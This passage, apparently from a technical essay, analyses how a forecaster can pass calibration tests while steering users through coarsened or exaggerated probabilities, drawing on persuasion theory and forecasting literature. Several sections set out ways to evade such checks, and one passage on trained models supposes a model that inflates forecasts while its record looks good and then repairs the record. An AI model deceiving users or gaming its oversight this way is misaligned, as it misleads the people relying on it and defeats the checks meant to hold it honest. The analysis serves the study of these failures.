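The floor argument compares taking the forecast at face value only with other rules that depend on the forecast alone. Jessica Hullman, writing on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog in 2024, warned that claims that calibration is enough for good decisions assume the decision-maker has no other information. Her example is a doctor who has talked to the patient and noticed things that the model has no data on. She points out that if nobody expected the doctor to know anything extra, we could just automate the decision.

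Suppose the user in the main example judges for himself whether each proposal is strong or weak, and is right three quarters of the time for both kinds. If he funds the proposals that look strong to him, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of them succeed, so each is worth 0.25 to him. Half of all proposals look strong to him, so he makes an average of 0.125 across all proposals. The table compares this with his other options, again for 100 proposals.

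| What he goes by | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded | Payoff per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own judgement | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| The coarse forecast | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Both, combined correctly | 37.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Truthful forecasts | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the user drops his own judgement and follows the coarse forecast, he gives up the 0.125 he could have made without a forecaster. The forecast is still calibrated, and he still has no swap regret, because swap regret only measures what he could gain by replacing one action with another every time he took it. It doesn't measure what he could gain by funding some of the proposals forecast at 0.6 and declining others.

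If he combines the two sources correctly, he does better than with either alone. He funds a proposal only when the forecast is 0.6 and it also looks strong to him. To see that this is right, he needs to know that 71% of such proposals succeed, compared with 44% of the proposals at 0.6 that look weak to him. He could work this out from the forecaster's method, or he could keep a record of outcomes and split it by his own judgement. (A forecaster that had to be calibrated within each of these two groups could not have given both of them 0.6.)

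A user who correctly combines the forecast with his own judgement also changes which forecasts work best for the forecaster. With the coarse forecasts, he funds only 43.75% of the proposals, fewer than the 50% he would fund if the forecaster told the truth. A forecaster that knows how accurate his judgement is, but can't see what he thinks of each proposal, does best by announcing about 0.71 for all the strong proposals and one in six of the weak ones. This forecast is just high enough for him to invest even when a proposal looks weak to him. He then funds 58% of the proposals and makes 0.33 on average. He therefore gets better forecasts when the forecaster expects him to use his own judgement.

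### When calibration is only approximate

The other way below the floor is through the error that any finite test has to allow. Let the average gap between forecast and frequency go up to 0.05. The forecaster can then announce 0.6 for all the strong proposals and three quarters of the weak ones. The user acts on 87.5% of the proposals, but only 54% of those succeed, and his payoff is

0.5 × 1 − 0.375 × 2 = −0.25.

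The user would have been better off ignoring the forecaster. In general, he loses 5ε per proposal when the allowed error is ε, up to 0.5. This part of the loss disappears as the test gets stricter, but he still loses 0.5 by not hearing the truth, even when the allowed error is zero.

Feng and Tang work out which forecasts serve the forecaster best under such an error budget when its payoff depends only on what the user does. They show that there is always an optimal set in which the highest forecasts are too high or exactly right, the lowest are too low or exactly right, and those in between are exactly right. In the main example, the forecasts of 0.6 are too high and those of 0.2 are accurate. A broker who earns a commission whether a client buys or sells could have reason to exaggerate at both ends.

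They also prove that the forecaster gains the same amount from the last bit of error in each wrong forecast. Otherwise, it could do better by moving some error to the forecasts where it gains more. In the main example, every extra 0.01 of allowed error lets the forecaster persuade the user to act on another 2.5% of the proposals.

Feng and Tang suggest that their result explains why neural networks' predictions are often too extreme at both ends, if we treat the training loss as the forecaster's payoff. This explanation seems doubtful, because networks that predict probabilities usually train on proper scoring rules, which penalize miscalibration. A forecaster with that payoff would have no reason to use any miscalibration it is allowed. Extreme forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is steering anyone.

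One would expect a looser test always to be worse for the user, but Feng and Tang construct a case in which it can be better. A quarter of the cases have a true conditional of about 0.1, half have 0.85 and a quarter have 1. The user has four actions:

- a gamble on failure, which he takes only if failure is almost certain
- a safe action worth 0
- a moderate bet on success, which he takes from 0.9 upwards
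- a large bet on success, which he takes only at a forecast of exactly 1

The forecaster likes the gamble on failure most, then the large bet, then the moderate bet, and gets nothing from the safe action.

Under exact calibration, the forecaster merges the cases at 0.85 with the certain ones into a group averaging 0.9. The user makes the moderate bet on all of them and earns 0. Raising the allowed error to 0.025 lowers his payoff to about −0.25, because the forecaster uses it to understate the cases at 0.1 until he bets on failure. With more error allowed, the forecaster can report 0.9 for the cases at 0.85 without using the certain cases to raise the average. It therefore reports more and more of the certain cases truthfully, and the user makes the large bet on those. At an error of 0.05, he earns about 2.2. Beyond that, the forecaster starts to report 1 for cases that can fail, and his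 payoff drops to minus infinity because Feng and Tang set the loss from a failed large bet at infinity.

The example depends on payoffs chosen to produce this result, and a user who set his tolerance slightly too high would be ruined. But it shows that a user can't find his best tolerance from the calibration error alone, because he also needs to know what the forecaster wants.

How the error is measured also matters. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, all of which are dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of which are wet. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make it perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is very close to zero by some measures. Yet anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above carries it on every dry day and leaves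 it at home on every wet one. By the measure used in this section so far, the average gap at each exact forecast, the error is about 50%.

A test that rounds forecasts to the nearest percent would miss some forecasts that harm the user. In the main example, a forecaster could announce 0.6 for 25 weak proposals in 100, 0.5999 for the 50 strong ones and 0.2 for the rest. After rounding, this record matches the coarse one, but the user funds only the proposals given 0.6, which are all weak, and loses 0.5 per proposal. A forecaster on commission has no reason to do this, but one that wanted to harm its user would.

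### Why bounds on regret miss the main loss

The forecasts' calibration error limits how much a user can lose by following them. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, he loses at most four times the calibration error compared with always acting on the base rate. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) instead compares him with a user who gets the same forecasts after each number has been corrected to how often the event happened when that number was forecast. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the difference is at most twice the calibration error.

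The payoffs in the main example run from −3 to 2, so both bounds need rescaling. With an error of 0.05, each bound then limits the user's regret to 0.5. His actual regret is 0.25 by either comparison, because he would have declined whether he used the base rate or a corrected forecast of 0.54.

A good score doesn't protect a user the way low calibration error does. Kleinberg and colleagues show this with a forecaster like the extreme one in the ten-day weather table, which is right 80% of the time and gets a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the 50% base rate. In their example, a user can bet on the event to win 0.9 or lose 0.1, or bet against it to win 0.1 or lose 0.9. He makes 0.4 per round on average if he always bets on the event, but only 0.3 if he follows the forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule allows the same kind of failure.

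None of these bounds limits what the user loses compared with the truth. The table gives his regret in the main example against three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Payoff from the benchmark | Regret with exact calibration | Regret with an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same forecasts, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Truthful forecasts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With exact calibration, both bounds are zero, but the user still loses 0.5. With an error of 0.05, the user loses 0.75, more than the 0.5 that either bound seems to allow.

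Correcting a forecast can turn every "0.6" into "0.54", but it can't turn some of them into "0.8" and others into "0.2", because the forecast contains no information that distinguishes the two kinds of proposal. The base rate is an even cruder benchmark, since it gives every case the same number. Measuring the loss from coarsening requires a benchmark that uses what the forecaster knows and didn't say.

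A user can lose nothing even when the forecaster is badly calibrated. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster that predicts 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Its calibration error is 0.2, but a user who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of his threshold. The investor would also lose nothing if this forecaster gave 0.4 for every weak proposal and 0.6 for every strong one. He would fund exactly the strong ones and make the full 0.5, while the perfectly calibrated coarse forecasts make him 0.

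Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass a calibration test, and Hu and Wu showed that it can also keep its users' regret low. Hu and Wu's procedure uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and it works even when an adversary picks the outcomes. After T forecasts, correcting them could raise any user's average payoff by at most on the order of 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Low regret is therefore no better evidence than calibration that a forecaster has told its users what it knows.

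## Does the steering work when trust rests only on a track record?

The prosecutor had to commit to an investigation in advance and report whatever it found, but nothing forces a forecaster on commission to do the same. Whenever it is supposed to give a weak proposal a probability of 0.2, it would earn more by saying 0.6, and the user can't detect the false forecast from one proposal.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split the commitment that persuasion theory assumes into three parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathers information, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender can't fabricate any. They prove that a sender can often do without the first two. In their example, a customer will adopt a product only if there is at least a 75% chance that it is good. The seller privately repeats the same test as often as it can and shows the customer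 one result, a favourable one if there is any. If the seller can run two tests on average, it picks a test whose favourable result would by itself mean an 83% chance that the product is good. The customer allows for results the seller may have withheld and lowers his estimate to 75%, so the seller does as well as with full commitment.

A forecaster that only announces numbers also lacks the third part, because it can make up any number it likes. Only the record of its forecasts and the actual outcomes can hold it to its rule.

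### The repeated game

In Jain and Perchet's game, the forecaster knows the process behind the outcomes, so it can work out the true conditional in every round. It announces a forecast, the user acts, and then both see the outcome. The user knows nothing about the process or the forecaster's method. Before each round, he runs the calibration test from the first section on the whole record so far. If the error is within the margin, he takes the next forecast at face value. If it isn't, he ignores the forecast and the forecaster incurs a penalty c each round until the record is back within the margin. The forecaster wants to maximize its long-run average payoff.

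Jain and Perchet assume that the process is stationary and ergodic, which means that its statistical pattern doesn't change over time and its long-run frequencies are the same on every path. The weather in their ten-day example follows such a process. In the long run, the true conditional probability of rain is 0.8 on half the days and 0.2 on the other half, so the weather example matches the main example, with rain in place of success.

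They also assume that the margins shrink to zero, but slowly enough for honest forecasters to pass in nearly every round, and that the penalty c for failing a round is above (1 + √2)L. Here L measures the forecaster's stake in the user's choices. It is the largest value of √(a² + b²) across the user's actions, where a and b are the forecaster's payoffs from an action when the outcome occurs and when it doesn't. For a commission of 1 that doesn't depend on the outcome, L is √2, so the penalty must be more than about 3.4 commissions.

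Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 shows that the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals the persuasion value, which is the most it could get if it could commit to a signal. In the main example, the forecaster can therefore get the user to act on up to 75% of the proposals, even without committing to a signal.

One half of the proof shows that the forecaster can get this much. In each round, it sees the true conditional and draws its forecast from the best signal. In the main example, it says 0.6 for a strong proposal and either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal probability, for a weak one. The success rate of proposals forecast at 0.6 approaches 60% by the law of large numbers. The margins shrink slowly enough that bad luck makes the forecaster fail in only a negligible share of rounds.

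The other half shows that the forecaster can't get more than the persuasion value. Suppose first that it always passes the calibration test. Its calibration error then shrinks to zero, so in the long run its forecasts must form a mean-preserving contraction of the true conditionals. The persuasion value is by definition the best payoff from any such contraction.

The remaining strategy is to fail on purpose. This could help because the forecasts in failed rounds still count towards the record, although the user ignores them. Let d be the share of failed rounds. Removing them from the record can raise the calibration error in the remaining rounds by up to √2·d, which is worth at most √2·L·d to the forecaster. (√2 is the greatest possible distance between a forecast and an outcome when we write each as a pair of probabilities, for success and failure.) Removing them can also improve the mix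 of forecasts that the user acts on, which is worth at most another L·d. The total gain is at most (1 + √2)L·d, which is less than the c·d that the forecaster loses by failing.

### Failing on purpose

Jain and Perchet suggest that an investor could punish an analyst by buying nothing, so that she earns no commission. This punishment is enough in the main example, although it falls well short of 3.4 commissions. The analyst earns only when she passes the calibration test and announces at least 0.6, and a calibrated record can't include that announcement for more than 75% of the proposals.

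A forecaster with a stake in the outcome is harder to deter. Suppose it has bet against the user, so that it gains 1 when a proposal he funds fails and loses 1 when one succeeds. If he acted on every forecast in a calibrated record, at least 60% of the proposals he funded would succeed, and the forecaster could do no better than to stop him from funding any. But suppose he declines whenever the record is outside the margin. The forecaster can then alternate between two rules:

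- While it is passing, it gives 0.6 to weak proposals and 0.4 to strong ones.
- While it is failing, it gives 0.6 to strong proposals and 0.4 to weak ones, until the record is good again.

A weak proposal at 0.6 is off by 0.4 and a strong one by only 0.2 in the other direction, so the forecaster has to spend two thirds of the rounds repairing its record. Over the whole record, the success rate at 0.6 is

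(1/3) × 0.2 + (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.6,

and the rate at 0.4 is correct in the same way. But the user funds proposals only in the other third of the rounds, when everything at 0.6 is weak. He loses 2 on each of these, or 0.33 per proposal overall, and the forecaster gains 0.1. Calibration no longer guarantees him at least 0, because that guarantee assumed that he acted on every forecast in the record.

A penalty of more than 0.15 per failed round would make this scheme unprofitable, since it fails two thirds of the time. The theorem's bound is much larger, but it covers every scheme and payoff. The user could also protect himself by keeping a separate record of the forecasts he acted on. In that record, forecasts of 0.6 would have a success rate of 20%.

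### The financial platform

The platform that announces 15% and 85% when it knows the chance of a good market is 5% or 95% is an application of the same theorem. Its market keeps its state from one day to the next with probability 95%. The two kinds of day are equally common, and the forecast of 15% covers eight-ninths of one and one-ninth of the other, so the market is good on

(8/9) × 5% + (1/9) × 95% = 15%

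of the days with that forecast. The calculation for 85% is the mirror image.

Jain and Perchet measure the platform's gain from engagement by how much more information a user needs to be 95% sure which state the market is in, and its gain in reputation by the square of the forecast's distance from 50%. Under their formulas, 15% and 85% are the best forecasts only if the reputation term has about 12.8 times the weight of the engagement term. The rounded daily payoffs are then as follows.

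| Forecasts | Engagement | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 15% and 85% | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| 5% and 95% (truthful) | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The platform would most like to announce 0% and 100%, but it doesn't know enough to do that and stay calibrated. Among the forecasts it can give, 15% and 85% are the two peaks of its payoff curve, so the string over the plot runs level between them. The platform therefore can't exaggerate without failing the calibration test, but it can be vague and still pass. A user who bet on the more likely state would be right on 85% of days instead of 95%. The user in the model keeps searching until he is 95% sure, so he spends longer searching but is no less accurate.

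### Passing without knowing anything

A good record doesn't even show that the forecaster has information to hide. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather and tries to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, Nature can make every day with a forecast below 50% wet and every other day dry, so no forecast comes close to how often it rains on the days it is given. If the forecaster randomises, Nature has to choose the weather without knowing which number the forecaster will draw.

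The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that some random method always works. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain for each day, round it to the nearest percent, and end up with a small calibration error. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the forecaster can do without seeing the plan, because a single random strategy keeps the expected error small against every plan. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that the error of such methods can fall in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and proves that in general it can't fall faster.

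A cleverer test wouldn't solve the problem. The survey reports a theorem by Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds. If such a test gives every forecaster who knows the true probabilities, say, a 95% chance of passing, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also have a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are. The proof again uses a game against Nature. Choosing the test at random and keeping the choice secret doesn't help, because this amounts to using another test of the same kind.

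But an ignorant forecaster can't steer well. Jain and Perchet show that if the outcomes come from an ergodic Markov chain (a process in which the next outcome depends only on the last few), the forecaster can stay calibrated to within a small error and guarantee itself roughly the payoff from announcing the base rate every time, even if it doesn't know the base rate at the start. If an adversary picks the outcomes, the payoff it can guarantee under the same calibration requirement is only the height of a string pulled tight under the payoff curve, whereas the persuasion value is the height of a string pulled tight over the curve.

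In the main example, both guarantees are zero, because the user declines at the base rate of 0.5. If the base rate were 0.65, the forecaster could get the user to act nearly every time when outcomes follow a Markov chain, but only 12.5% of the time against an adversary, because the adversary could make just under 60% of the proposals succeed in seven-eighths of the rounds and all of them in the rest. The platform could guarantee itself 2.65 with a Markov chain and 2.59 against an adversary, compared with 3.00 when it is informed. A forecaster can therefore gain the user's trust through calibration even if it knows nothing, but it needs information to exploit that trust.

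### A user who learns from his own payoffs

A user might give up on checking forecasts and do whatever has worked. Jain and Perchet model him with a mean-based learning algorithm. Each time he sees a forecast, he adds up what each action would have earned in past rounds with the same forecast, and almost always picks the action with the highest total. Several standard learning algorithms work like this.

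The forecaster can provably still get the persuasion value from a user whose trust rests only on a track record, and sometimes more. In one example, the true conditional probabilities are again 0.2 and 0.8, equally common, but the user has four actions.

| Action | User's payoff on failure / success | Forecaster's payoff on failure / success | Best for the user when the chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
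| A | 8 / 0 | 2 / 2 | up to 25% |
| B | 7 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 25% to 50% |
| C | 3 / 7 | 4 / 0 | 50% to 75% |
| D | 0 / 8 | 2 / 2 | above 75% |

If the user takes calibrated forecasts at face value, the forecaster can't average more than 2. The forecaster gets 2 when the user picks A or D. The user picks B only when the chance of success is at most 50%, so B gives the forecaster at most 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the same goes for C. The forecaster would do better if the user chose B when the chance of success was 80%, but no calibrated forecast would make him do that.

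A learning user will do it if the forecaster first teaches him a habit that later becomes wrong. For the first half of the game, the forecaster says "low" when the true conditional probability is 0.2 and "high" when it is 0.8. The user learns to answer "low" with A and "high" with D, and the forecaster earns 2 per round until it swaps the labels for the second half.

After the swap, "low" means an 80% chance of success, but the user still has a long history in which it meant 20%. Suppose that history has N rounds. After n more rounds, the overall success rate at "low" reaches 25% when

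0.2N + 0.8n = 0.25(N + n), or n = N/11.

So he keeps choosing A for one-eleventh of the second half and then switches to B. The rate keeps rising but only reaches 50% at the end, so he stays with B, which now gives the forecaster 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per round. The same thing happens in reverse with "high" and C. The forecaster's average is (1/11) × 2 + (10/11) × 3.2 = 34/11 in the second half and (2 + 34/11)/2 = 28/11, or about 2.55, over the whole game.

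The user averages 6.4 in the first half and 3.6 in the second, or 5 overall. By the end, half of the outcomes after each label are successes, and no single action would have averaged more than 5 after either label. He therefore has no regret, though he would have averaged 6.4 if the forecasts had been truthful throughout.

Checking calibration would have protected the user. If the label "low" had been a forecast of 20%, the success rate of proposals with that forecast would have risen to 50% during the second half, and the forecaster would have failed the test. The trick also works only with some sets of actions. It gains the forecaster nothing in the main example, because a learning user keeps funding proposals with a given label only while funding past proposals with that label would at least have broken even. This allows one weak proposal for every two strong ones, the same ratio that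 calibration allows.

### When miscalibration has a price

The users so far haven't considered the forecaster's motives. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a customer who knows those motives and works out what the forecaster will do. Their model replaces the test with a penalty on the gap between forecasts and actual frequencies.

*Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (Guo and Shmaya, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. A product has quality 0, 2 or 4 with equal chances. The customer gains its quality minus 3 if he buys, and an online platform earns 1 per sale. With commitment, the platform would describe every product of quality 2 or 4 as "2 or 4, equally likely". The average quality is then 3, just enough for him to buy, so the platform makes a sale two thirds of the time. Without commitment, it has an incentive to describe products of quality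 0 the same way, at a cost of λ for each.

If λ is at least 1, the penalty for miscalibration at least offsets the gain from an extra sale, and the platform does as well as with commitment. If λ is below 1, the customer can't buy every time he sees the good description, because the platform would then give it to all its worst products. In equilibrium he buys with probability λ after the good description, which removes that incentive, and the platform earns 2λ/3. The customer earns 0 whatever λ is, since he is indifferent whenever he buys. A higher penalty therefore benefits only the platform, by making its claims more believable.

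The same reasoning applies to the main example. Giving a weak proposal 0.6 adds 0.4 to the total gap, so the forecaster incurs a penalty of 0.4λ and earns a commission if the user acts. λ = 2.5 is enough for the user to act on the full 75% of proposals. At λ = 1, the user can act on only 40% of the proposals rated 0.6, or 30% of all proposals. The forecaster couldn't get its 50% by being truthful at λ = 1 either, because the user knows that rating a weak proposal 0.8 would incur a penalty of only 0.6 and earn a commission of 1.

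The result for high λ is exact when the penalty rises in proportion to the gap. Under a smooth penalty, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of distance between distributions), the penalty for a slight miscalibration is tiny relative to the gap. Guo and Shmaya show that, however high λ is, the platform would then always cheat a little if the customer always bought. The platform can still get as close as it likes to the commitment payoff if λ is high enough.

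### Short records, hidden outcomes and changing conditions

Theorem 1 is about long-run averages, so it leaves room for a forecaster to gain from miscalibrated forecasts early on. Jain and Perchet prove that one set of error margins shrinks slowly enough. It allows an error of 1/T^(1/4) after T rounds, plus an extra allowance that depends on the process. The margin works like the error budget from the previous section, except that it shrinks as the record grows. Even without the extra allowance, a forecaster could say 0.6 for every proposal in the main example and expect to stay within the margin for about 2,500 proposals. The early gains don't affect the average over an infinite game, but a forecaster that will make only a few hundred forecasts could take them without ever being caught.

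Long-range forecasters build up a track record slowly. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's study of pundits who made 10-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. Forecasts that far off would fail any reasonable calibration test, but listeners had to wait ten years for the data.

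A short record can also help a user who judges it strictly. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025), the sender commits to a rule, but the user doesn't see it and judges messages only by a limited sample of past messages and outcomes. As the sample grows, the sender's payoff approaches the persuasion value. With a small sample, a sender that leaves the user exactly at his threshold runs a risk, because the sample will fall below it by chance about half the time.

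Suppose the user in the main example looks at 100 past proposals that the forecaster recommended and funds new ones only if at least 60 succeeded. If the forecaster recommends half of the weak proposals, as before, there is about a 46% chance that he stops listening, and he funds only 41% of all proposals on average. The forecaster does best by recommending about a quarter of the weak proposals. The user then funds about 60% of all proposals and makes about 0.24 on each proposal he sees, whereas he would make nothing if the record were very long. Sood and Best prove that in the prosecutor's case, some finite sample size makes the prosecutor misreport least. But they also find that small samples can make a sender merge rare cases with common ones even when the sender and the user have identical goals.

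If the user never learns the outcomes, he can't check calibration, but he can still count how often the forecaster uses each message. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), by Jain, finds that repetition can restore part of the sender's power to commit in this case, because equilibrium restricts how often the sender can use each message. A user could, for example, stop listening to a forecaster that said 0.6 more than 75% of the time, though he couldn't tell whether it had given the 0.6 to the right proposals. Jain contrasts this result with a model by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos in which repetition without feedback doesn't help a sender reach the persuasion payoff, even when both sides are patient.

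A forecaster that coarsens by a fixed rule can lose calibration when conditions change. If the share of strong proposals falls from 50% to 40%, truthful forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 are still calibrated, but the coin-tossing forecaster now gives 0.6 to 40 strong and 30 weak proposals in every 100, and only 54% of those 70 succeed. This is why Jain and Perchet's margins need the extra allowance, which covers the time the mix of cases takes to settle. Honest forecasters don't need it, so a user who left it out could catch some forecasters that coarsen by a fixed rule without failing additional honest ones.

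He wouldn't catch a forecaster that kept count of strong and weak proposals. If it gives 0.6 to one weak proposal for every two strong ones it has seen, it stays calibrated however the mix changes. Jain and Perchet prove that, for any process, a forecaster using finitely many numbers is calibrated exactly when each forecast matches, in the long run, the average true conditional probability of the cases that receive it. They leave open the best calibrated strategy for an arbitrary process. In the main example, drift makes steering only slightly harder.

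### Models with fixed weights

A trained model with fixed weights follows its forecasting rule without a test to enforce it. Before a case arrives, the weights already determine the probability of each possible forecast for any input. If training has produced a model that forecasts 0.6 for strong proposals and for half of the weak ones, it will keep doing so even if no test penalizes deviations. Jain and Perchet's best strategy is also a fixed rule of this kind, since each forecast depends only on the current true conditional.

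This commitment lasts only until someone retrains or replaces the model, and one version's record is weak evidence about the next. Even with fixed weights, the model may not treat similar proposals alike over time. If its input includes its past forecasts and their outcomes, it could give weak proposals 0.6 while its record is good, then repair the record once it worsens.

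## Does requiring sharp forecasts stop it?

Merging strong and weak proposals under the same probability keeps a forecaster calibrated but pulls the forecasts towards the base rate. A user who checked sharpness as well as calibration might therefore detect the merging.

### The sharpness principle

Gneiting and colleagues' rule is that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They intended it for a user who has to rank several forecasters. The two forecasters in their bell-curve simulation had equally flat histograms, but the rule distinguishes them because the informed forecaster's 90% intervals (ranges that should contain the outcome nine times in ten) were narrower, averaging 3.29 wide compared with 4.65 for the other forecaster.

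They also conjectured a stronger "sharpness principle", which holds that a forecaster as sharp as calibration allows must be announcing the true probabilities. They deliberately stated it loosely because it fails under some definitions of calibration.

In one of their constructions, a quantity follows a bell curve around zero on each of two days, with a variance of 1 on the first day and 1/16 on the second. A forecaster can issue suitably shaped forecasts with variances of about 0.63 for the first day and 0.16 for the second, and the histogram will be flat because the errors on the two days cancel. These forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions, so the forecaster is sharper than one who knows the true distributions.

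The histogram pools all the forecasts. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, a 2009 note, left open which kinds of calibration would make the ideal forecaster the single sharpest one. According to Pohle (*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, 2020), Tsyplakov answered this in 2011 with a proof that uses calibration as defined in the first section, which is checked separately for the cases given each forecast.

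### Refinement

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) compares calibrated forecasters by how refined they are. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could reproduce B's, tossing coins where necessary. In the main example, anyone with the truthful forecasts can produce the coarse ones by changing every 0.8 to 0.6 and tossing a coin to decide whether to change each 0.2 to 0.6 as well. Someone with only the coarse forecasts can't recover the truthful ones, because a forecast of 0.6 doesn't show whether the proposal is strong or weak.

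This is the relation between true conditionals and calibrated forecasts from the second section, with A's forecasts replacing the true conditionals. The least refined forecaster always announces the base rate, and the most refined announces only 0 or 1 and is always right.

More refined forecasts are at least as good for every user who relies on forecasts alone. DeGroot and Fienberg report that forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B exactly when every convex function has at least as high an average over A's forecasts as over B's. A user's best expected payoff is a convex function of the forecast, so on average he does at least as well with A as with B.

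Refinement often can't rank two calibrated forecasters, because neither one's forecasts contain enough information to reproduce the other's. DeGroot and Fienberg use strictly proper scores to rank such pairs. Any such score also puts the more refined of two calibrated forecasters ahead when refinement can rank them.

### Splitting the Brier score

To see what the Brier score rewards, group the cases by forecast. If the outcome occurs with frequency r among the cases given q, their average score is

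r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

This is the formula from the first section with r in place of the true conditional. Now average over all the forecasts and write b for the base rate. The average of r(1 − r) equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of r, so

Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (r − b)² + average of (q − r)².

Murphy introduced this split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The first term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change. The second is resolution, which equals the variance of the forecasts if the forecaster is calibrated. The third is the calibration error, measured here by squaring each gap between forecast and frequency.

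The table applies the split to the main example and adds an extreme forecaster that announces 1 for every strong proposal and 0 for every weak one.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Extreme | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Coarse | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Base rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

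The coarse forecasts lose two thirds of the resolution, while the extreme ones lose none because they still separate strong proposals from weak ones perfectly. Only the probabilities in the extreme forecasts are wrong.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting cases into bins and then labelling the bins. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one has sorted the days perfectly but labelled them badly. The resulting Brier score is 1/16, which is better than the 1/4 for a calibrated forecast of 50% every day, since lower scores are better. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

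### Only the truth reaches the maximum

Write P for the true conditional of a case and F for its forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, the average of P among the cases that receive a forecast F is F itself. The deviations P − F therefore average to zero at every forecast, and the variance of P splits into two parts:

Var(P) = Var(F) + average of (P − F)².

Var(P) is the resolution of truthful forecasts, and Var(F) is the resolution of the forecaster's actual forecasts. The last term can't be negative, so no calibrated forecaster has more resolution than a truthful one. That term is zero only if F equals P with probability one, so truthful forecasts are the only calibrated ones with maximal resolution.

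In the main example, the strong half of the proposals are off by 0.2 and a quarter of all proposals are weak ones off by 0.4, so the last term is

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.06.

This is the difference between the scores of 0.22 and 0.16. It is the forecaster's excess score, meaning how far its Brier score lies above the best it could have achieved with its information. By the formula in the first section, the excess score equals the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true conditionals, even if the forecaster isn't calibrated.

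The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score for outcomes with finitely many values. DeGroot and Fienberg show that for a calibrated forecaster of a yes/no event, any such score is the average of a strictly convex function of the forecasts, and merging two different conditional probabilities into one forecast always lowers that average.

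A calibrated forecaster therefore could not steer a user who could insist on maximal resolution. But the user would need to know the maximum, and the forecaster would have to reach it exactly.

### A minimum level of sharpness

Suppose the user instead sets a minimum resolution in the case with three equally common kinds of proposal, whose true conditionals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. He again acts at 0.6 and above. The minimum is 0.045, which for a calibrated forecaster here is the same as a Brier score of at most 0.205. The forecaster can meet this requirement in two simple ways by merging two kinds of proposal.

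| Forecasts | Brier score | Share of proposals he funds | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.19 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Top two merged: 0.2, 0.65 | 0.205 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Bottom two merged: 0.35, 0.8 | 0.205 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Merging the bottom two kinds doesn't change the user's payoff, because he would have declined both. Merging the top two kinds halves his payoff and doubles the forecaster's commission. Both mergers give the same sharpness score, so no minimum score can allow one and forbid the other.

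Neither set of merged forecasts is more refined than the other, because someone who sees "0.65" can't pick out the 0.8 cases and someone who sees "0.35" can't pick out the 0.2 cases. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) proves that one calibrated forecaster scores at least as well as another under every suitable scoring rule exactly when its forecasts are at least as spread out by the convex-function criterion above, which equal variance doesn't guarantee.

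The forecaster can do slightly better than merging the top two entirely. Out of 48 proposals, 16 of each kind, it can announce

- 0.6 for all 16 middling proposals, 10 strong ones and 1 weak one
- 0.8 for the other 6 strong ones
- 0.2 for the other 15 weak ones.

These forecasts are calibrated and have a resolution of exactly 0.045. The user funds 33 of the 48 proposals, or 69%, and his payoff falls to 1/8. Leaving some strong proposals at 0.8 adds enough resolution to offset what the forecaster loses by including a weak one.

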